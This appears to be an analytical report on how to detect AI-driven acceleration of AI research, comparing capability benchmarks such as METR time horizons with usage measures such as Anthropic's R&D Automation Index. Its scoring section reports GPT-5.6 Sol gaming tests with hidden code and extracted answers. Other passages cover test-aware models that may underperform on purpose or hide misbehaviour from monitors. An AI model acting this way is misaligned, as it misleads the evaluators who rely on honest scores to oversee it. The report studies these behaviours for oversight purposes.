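| Anthropic | Twice the expected pace, plausibly because of automation | Observed or expected speed-up |
| Google | Use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Mainly observed speed-up, plus tests |
| Google | A model can automate any of its AI research teams | Tests and its own research experience |
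| OpenAI | High: as good as an engineer assistant for every researcher | Judgement of capability, which tests can inform |
| OpenAI | Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a fivefold pace for months | Capability or observed speed-up |

The companies therefore use both kinds of evidence, but a company that waits for a measured speed-up will act only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic's "expect", OpenAI's superhuman scientist and Google's "alert thresholds" allow for earlier warning. Google's thresholds are meant to trigger when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. All three wordings require some way to anticipate the acceleration, and capability tests are the obvious candidate.

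The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite in August. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates to 2023.

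In late November the company went further and proposed thresholds for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing them on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options. Lower is better.

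Perplexity would be a very early signal, because a company can compute it while a model is still in training. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI attributed the last clear acceleration to reasoning models, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could have missed it. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

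### The case for tests as the earlier signal

The main argument for tests is that they don't depend on anyone using the model. A company could run all 28 PostTrainBench tasks on a new model in under half a day if it had 28 processors. If the score is high enough to cause concern, the company can strengthen its safeguards before the model does any research.

Company policies don't take full advantage of the chance to test models before using them. Google requires its full assessment before a model's first *external* deployment, by which time its staff may have used the model for months. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. So the public may hear about a model's research skills only after the model has begun doing research. A test gives early warning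 only if someone runs it and acts on the result before internal deployment.

Outsiders can also repeat a test, which they can't do with a count of the work inside a company. Running an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench costs up to about $840 in processor rental and $600 to $750 in model fees, which a university group could afford. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. Outside testers may also have no say in a company's own decisions. According to the critic of OpenAI's red line, the company's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

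The remaining argument for capability tests is that their results can be extrapolated. Time horizons have grown fairly steadily since 2019 across models from several companies, so a regulator can estimate when they will reach a given length. Usage shares are harder to extrapolate because they can't rise above 100% and can jump when a company changes its tools or its way of counting.

The record of such estimates is mixed. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about three hours by February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator relying on the old trend would not have expected that level until around March 2027, more than a year too late. A four-month doubling time would have given about eight hours, which is much closer but still too low.

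Anthropic had the same difficulty setting a safety margin in advance. Its early policy asked for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

Extrapolation has since become harder, because METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. A forecaster can use that minimum and an assumed doubling time to calculate the latest date by which models should reach 64 hours, but not how much sooner they might.

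## Why can a capability test warn too early, too late or not at all?

A regulator who uses a capability test as an alarm picks a level, such as a 50% time horizon of 64 hours, and acts when a model's score reaches it. The alarm comes too early if models reach the level while AI still does little to speed up research. It comes too late if models already speed up research while scoring below the level, and it never comes if the test can't measure scores that high. The table sorts the causes of these errors by direction.

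| Cause | Makes the alarm early | Makes the alarm late or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | Testers use software tuned to the test | Testers use worse tools, prompts or budgets than the company's staff, or the model holds back |
| Saturation | Errors in task lengths inflate the highest horizons | The test has too few hard tasks to register a higher score |
| Scoring | Cheating counts as success | Cheating counts as failure on tasks the model could have solved honestly |
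| Weak link to real work | Skill at tidy tasks doesn't carry over to research | Models fail at open-ended research but speed it up in other ways |

### The elicitation gap

Engineers can often make a model much more capable after its main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published techniques and sorts them into five kinds: giving the model tools, such as a web browser; writing better prompts; building software that splits a problem into steps and shares it between copies of the model; generating many answers and picking the best; and fine-tuning the model (training it briefly) on better data.

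These techniques raise scores on different benchmarks, so the researchers converted each gain into computing power:

**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, and *C′* is the amount needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and many above 20. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which needs no training, improved results on one set of language tests as much as training with more than 26 times the computing power would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

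A test with plain prompts would therefore have missed skills that other people could later draw out of the same model cheaply. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the dangerous level of capability. Their estimates are rough because they rely on other people's results and because a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Part of the 2023 gap has probably closed, because companies now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them.

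The software around a model can still change its score a great deal, as on PostTrainBench. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when run in specialised software that rival developers can't use. It scored 62.7% in the benchmark's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. An alarm set at 80% would have gone off only with the specialised software. Strong elicitation can also cause a false alarm, because the higher score overstates the model's ability if the specialised software suits these puzzles better than ordinary work.

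METR's time horizon seems less sensitive to agent software. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that much of the recent progress came from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's plain agent software misses it. Nikola Jurkovic had already checked this for METR (2026) by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When he resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's software in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

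Jurkovic's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, checking in as the agent works, whereas the models do METR's tasks alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was there. So the critic could be right that the new software made programmers faster, even though it didn't help models finish long tasks unaided. The check covered two models from 2025 and didn't include fine-tuning or companies' internal tools.

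A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware of being tested, and as behaving better when they are. It warns that capable models may also hold back on other tests. In November 2026, METR published a study in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests (which examine how a model behaves) and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake.

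A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it, and the study doesn't show that models held back on capability tests. METR uses automated monitors to look for deliberate underperformance. Another check would be to compare the model's scores with its ordinary work inside the company. If it does research tasks there that it failed in testing, its test score is unreliable.

### Saturation

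METR's current horizons come from a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When a model solves most of the long tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50% beyond the lengths the suite covers well, so the horizon depends mainly on the shape of the curve. METR therefore considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

Horizon estimates are very uncertain even well below 16 hours. On the earlier, smaller suite, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of the confidence interval to the top would take about 14 months. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because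 models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Errors in the human completion times can also inflate the highest horizons. If some tasks have the wrong length, success seems to fall more gradually as tasks get longer. For a model that solves most of the suite, this flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. In March 2026, Alexander Barry estimated for METR (2026) that correcting for this might cut the top models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. At the four-month doubling time, a 30% cut would mean that an alarm based on the uncorrected horizons went off about two months early, and a 60% cut about five months early.

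Running out of hard tasks is a bigger problem for an alarm. An alarm set at 8 hours would have gone off in February 2026, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. An alarm set at 64 hours could go off at almost any time, because the suite can't distinguish a 30-hour model from a 100-hour one. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone who appears to be a METR researcher conceded that even Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately.

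The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April, and five months of growth at that rate would bring it to about 42 hours, close to a working week. But 16 hours was only a minimum, so the trend could have been faster or slower over those months.

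Longer tasks bring a new source of error because paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive, so human times may be estimated rather than measured. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as *estimated* to take humans far longer than the old ones. Tom Cunningham had already raised this problem with the previous suites, in which most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. If the estimates for long tasks are double the true times, models seem to gain an extra doubling as they move from short tasks to long ones. Horizons then appear to grow faster than they do, and an alarm goes off one doubling too early. If the estimates are too low, the alarm comes late.

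### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

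| How cheating attempts count | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

If the alarm is set at 64 hours, the standard method puts the model two and a half doublings below it, or about 10 months away at a four-month doubling time. The other two methods put the model above it already. The lowest and highest estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress.

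No method of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures is fair if the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but makes the warning late if it could have. Counting them as successes makes the warning early, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the work. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

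METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. The standard score of 11.3 hours supports this judgement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR was probably right, but whether to raise an alarm depended on expert judgement, based partly on evidence from the company under review, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the post. METR wrote that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, and that nobody should treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

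Clearer rules could reduce cheating, since METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. It is harder to guarantee that all cheating is detected. An automated scanner flags suspicious runs and several people check them, but any cheating they miss counts as success and inflates the measured time horizon. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. It would worry more if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it.

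Measurement problems can also leave a model without a published score. METR publishes a time horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, and its results page has listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one. METR says such gaps are generally due to its limited capacity. A warning system that relies on one small organisation may therefore fail to warn simply because that organisation lacks capacity.

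### The weak link to real work

An accurate score can still be a poor guide to how much a model speeds up research. In early 2025, the best models could fix between 40% and 52% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, without help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR then ran to test how such models affected programmers' productivity.

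Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, while experts in economics and machine learning forecast cuts of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had sped them up.

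An alarm set at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have been a false alarm for this group. The result doesn't generalise to all programmers, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards. AI might have helped a newcomer to the same code. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting.

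METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less among the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part.

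METR's trial was missing the tasks and developers that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gains were likely larger than the measured ones. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. This kind of trial needs people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful. METR is redesigning the study and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, tasks that it chooses itself, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would remove the problem of developers withholding tasks but make it harder to recruit the keenest users of AI.

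METR (2026) also measured how far benchmark scores overstate the quality of AI-written code. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI models without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by humans that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the share of AI solutions that maintainers approved was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, and others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

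The gap may also have widened by about 10 points a year, but METR considers the evidence for this weak, and the widening mostly disappears if only the best model at each date is counted. The study also doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

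Kwa's note gives a reason to expect the gap on any automatically graded test. Companies train models heavily on tasks a computer can grade, so the tasks that are easiest to turn into a test are also the ones models have practised most. He adds that some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A more capable model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to sort out.

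AI research includes much work that no computer can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on such work. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

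Both authors rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing processors. The researchers had surveyed twelve colleagues beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered a question about how the agent would fail wrongly expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Instead, it lacked judgement. On the first question it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agent added caveats to its claims instead of changing its approach.

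This is a small study, with only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the scores weren't close to acceptance, and the agent's papers broke the conference's page limit. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, failed in similar ways. METR's November update gives similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

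Data from inside the companies suggest a similar gap on everyday tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at roughly four months per doubling, a warning that treated benchmark horizons as real ones would come about 20 months early.

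Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It timed people who were new to the tasks, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Like an elicitation gap, this gap is a problem mainly if it widens after the regulator has set the alarm threshold. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. But his figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustment for ambiguous and unsolvable requests, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would keep the horizon shorter.

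If a regulator set the alarm on open-ended research and waited until agents could write papers that experts would accept, the warning would probably come too late. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score, which agents already do well. Their agents failed at open-ended research in the same year that METR found the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which by October was probably due mostly to AI.

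## What do usage measures count, and when do they rise?

Usage measures count real research work, so nobody has to guess how test scores relate to that work. But companies count different things, and each count can rise for reasons unrelated to faster progress.

| Measure | Example | What can raise it without faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | AI writes longer code, or more code nobody needs |
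| Share of research work led by AI | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | AI takes the easy tasks, or the rater becomes more generous |
| Number of agents running | About 30,000 at Anthropic, August 2026 | More copies work on the same problem |
| Computing power for internal agents | 100-fold rise in its share at OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | Agents use more computing power per task |
| Staff time by activity | Share of researchers' hours spent coding | Staff enjoy working with AI |
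| Staff reports | 2x value of work in METR's survey, March 2026 | Staff overestimate what AI does for them |

The number of agents is the hardest of these to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 30,000 agents were running at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If ten copies of an agent try the same fix and the company keeps one result, they still count as ten agents.

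Computing power is a somewhat better measure, because a company that gives processors to its agents has fewer left for other experiments. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise was in a share of its research computing power. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and large multiples are easy to reach from such a small base.

Staff reports are easy to collect, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. METR thought Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

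### How much code does AI write?

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at more than a quarter in October 2024 and well over 30% in April 2025. The two companies' figures aren't comparable because Pichai was counting AI suggestions that engineers had accepted, which can be as small as the end of a line, while Anthropic's agents write whole changes.

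A share of code also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If people write as many lines by hand as they did before AI, the share follows from the growth in total output:

**AI's share of code = 1 − 1 ÷ (growth in total output)**

The share is 80% when output is five times the old level and 95% when it is 20 times, so output can quadruple while the share rises by only 15 points. Anthropic's eightfold output would imply a share of 87.5%, which is consistent with "over 80%".

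Output per person shows the growth more clearly. Kwa gives Anthropic's figures as 2.5 times the pre-2025 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

The share was much lower outside the AI companies. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. It used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

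### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Code is only one part of research, so Anthropic built a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September 2026, alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The index sorts research work by how much of it AI does, on a six-level scale that Epoch AI developed.

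| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 combined |
| AL1 and AL2 | Mostly people, with some help from AI | (included above) |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
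| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

Anthropic published the 26% and a combined figure of more than 90% for AL3 and above, and the other shares follow by subtraction. News reports often confused the two figures. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude "also collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work", as if this were in addition to the 26%. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, described the 90% as all work in which Claude takes any part, which would also include levels below AL3.

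The 90% figure mostly covers people working with an assistant, and it can hardly rise further. The 26% figure is the AL4 share, which covers work that people have largely handed over to AI. It was under 1% in February, so it is the figure that has risen.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings by assessing internal records of the work, such as Slack messages and other documents. This lets the company rate far more work than people could read. However, the records probably capture agents' work better than people's, because agents log every step and people don't. The rater may also be biased towards work by models like itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Switching to a newer model as the rater could also change the index even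 if the work stays the same. To guard against this, the company could have the new rater reassess earlier months and have people rate a random sample.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that take one day each, and people lead 74 tasks that take five days each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the working time. We earlier treated the 26% as a share of time when working out the speed-up it implies. If it is closer to a share of tasks, and AI takes the short ones first, the implied speed-up is smaller.

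The levels can make progress look more sudden than it is. If many kinds of work are just below the threshold between "collaborates" and "leads", one modest improvement in the model can move them all to "leads". Improvements within a level don't change the index.

This makes it hard to predict when the index will reach a given trigger, such as 50%. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% around February 2027. But the adoption of new tools often follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the share led by AI divided by the rest) grow at a constant rate. Those odds went from about 1 to 99 in February to 26 to 74 in August, so they doubled roughly every five weeks. At that rate the index would reach 50% in October 2026. We can't tell from two published points which curve is right, and the two estimates are about four months apart.

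### Why usage lags behind skill

Staff don't hand over a task as soon as a model can do it, because they have to trust the result. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour, and writing the prompt and checking the output takes 15 minutes. If a failure only means doing the task by hand, using the model saves time once it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If a failure instead goes unnoticed and wastes ten hours of work, the model has to succeed more than 92.5% of the time to save time. So a model's success rate can climb from 50% to 90% with no effect on how much high-stakes work people give it, and a few more percentage points can then shift a lot of work at once.

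Tooling also takes time, as it did at Anthropic, where output per engineer stayed flat until Claude could run code itself. Permissions can limit usage too, because an agent can't do much research unless the company lets it read internal code, start experiments and use computing power. A careful company will want to monitor how the agent uses that access. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. If a company restricted its agents after a safety incident, its usage measures would fall even though its models were as capable as before.

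Usage and its benefits can also grow without a new model, as people gradually change their habits and learn which requests work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer with AI than without it, and Kwa attributes part of this slowdown to their inexperience with the tools.

These delays seem to have become fairly short for coding. Daniotti and colleagues found that the share of AI-written code jumped soon after major model releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that the effects of AI tools on developers' output track the timing of major launches. Programmers already have the tools and habits for working with AI, so they can often switch to a better model without changing much else. Researchers have no equally settled way to hand AI tasks such as choosing which experiment to run, so the delay there is probably longer.

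### Why usage can rise without acceleration

If managers tell staff to use AI, or judge them by how much they use it, usage rises whether or not the research gets faster. Kwa says researchers could spend their time in ways that aren't the most helpful to research, for reasons that include company policy, convenience and the fact that writing code with AI is often more fun.

Usage measures can also rise because AI makes it easy to produce work of little value. Redwood Research published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate "lots of very low value code". A reader objected that developers at a good company are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a lot for this to be true. But well-written code can still have little value, like some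 of the tools that Kwa's colleagues built at METR.

A measure can also change because of who is counted. Anthropic calculates output per person by dividing all merged code by the number of "active contributors", which Kwa explains as everyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise even if nobody wrote more code, and if sales staff started coding with AI, the average would probably fall. Kwa doesn't think either has distorted the figure much.

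Demirer and colleagues provide the best evidence that more code needn't mean more finished work. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. They matched each new user with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately, which would have made a comparison with them misleading.

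The gains shrink at each step from writing code to publishing a finished version:

| What developers produced | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

An early-warning system would have recorded a 180% increase if it tracked commits, but only 30% if it tracked releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need longer to find them.

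They favour the explanation that people still have to review changes and prepare releases, and extra code can't replace that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, from 0 if neither can replace the other to infinity if they are interchangeable. If code and human review count equally at first and review time stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the amount of code would raise finished output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

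The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too, as Claude writes more of the code.

The GitHub results may not carry over fully to AI research. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe most companies' internal software, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Researchers also write a lot of code for use in a single experiment, and that code needs less review than software that strangers will install. Experiments are more likely to be held up by limited computing power or by deciding what to test than by review.

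### Inferring a speed-up from code output

Kwa's July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, is an attempt to get from code output to a speed-up despite these problems. His starting point is a standard formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas:

**U = M^β**

Here *U* is how many times more productive each researcher has become, *M* is the growth in code output, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and β at one half, this gives the 2.8x gain mentioned earlier.

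Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1 between code and other research work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Nobody knows the true value, but it barely affects the estimated gain in productivity, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If AI had made code both very quick to write and very valuable, they would have written far more than eight times as much. So if code is of little use without other work, AI must have made coding enormously faster, and researchers now spend most of their time on other things. If code can replace other work, AI must have made coding only moderately faster, and researchers now spend nearly all their time on it.

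In the more general model, when researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the quantities are related by:

**M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)**

where *g* is how much faster an hour of coding has become. Setting *M* to 8 gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Productivity gain (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
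| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The estimate depends least on σ when output has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold growth. The method will work less well as output grows further, because the estimate will depend more on σ. At 20 times the old output, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 would cut the estimated gain from about 4.5x to 3.4x. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding, since each value of σ implies a different amount.

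Kwa then considers that some code matters more than other code. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Allowing for longer code lowers it to around 2x, as noted earlier, but Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth since late 2025. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that the later models aren't much wordier. But if AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, the first estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5x.

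We can test the method roughly on the GitHub data. The developers' lines of code grew 17.3-fold, so the simple formula would make them about 4.2 times as productive, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases. This isn't a fair test of Kwa's figure for Anthropic, whose staff are paid to use their time well and whose count includes only merged code. A release may also contain more than it used to. Still, the threefold difference suggests that any speed-up estimated from code output should be checked against something closer to the end of the process, such as the number of completed experiments.

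### The case for usage measures

Usage measures have advantages as warning signals because they record the work that could speed up research, including messy tasks that nobody has turned into a test. They also can't run out of hard tasks, though a measure expressed as a share can approach 100%.

Usage measures don't depend on testers getting the best out of a model. The people using it are researchers with deadlines and the company's best tools, and a skill they can't draw out isn't speeding up the company's research yet. But usage measures give no warning of skills that staff will discover later.

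Companies also already have much of the data. Anthropic's monitors alone analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. METR (2026) tried to estimate time saved from such logs, using 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures overstate the gain for the job as a whole because they cover only tasks on which staff chose to use the agent, and some of those may be tasks they would never have done by hand.

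Logs could also show which work AI is taking over. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could use such a list to sort their usage logs into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". A rise in the second category would be a more serious warning, because people still mostly choose experiments themselves. A common list would also make it easier to compare companies.

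Outsiders currently see only what the companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Even full access would leave some questions open. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

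## In what order did the signals move at Anthropic?

Anthropic is the best test case so far, because METR could compare its test results and usage figures with an estimate of how fast its models were improving. Inside the company, capability test results and code output both moved in 2025, months before AI became the main cause of faster progress. The public learned about most of this between June and November 2026.

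### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

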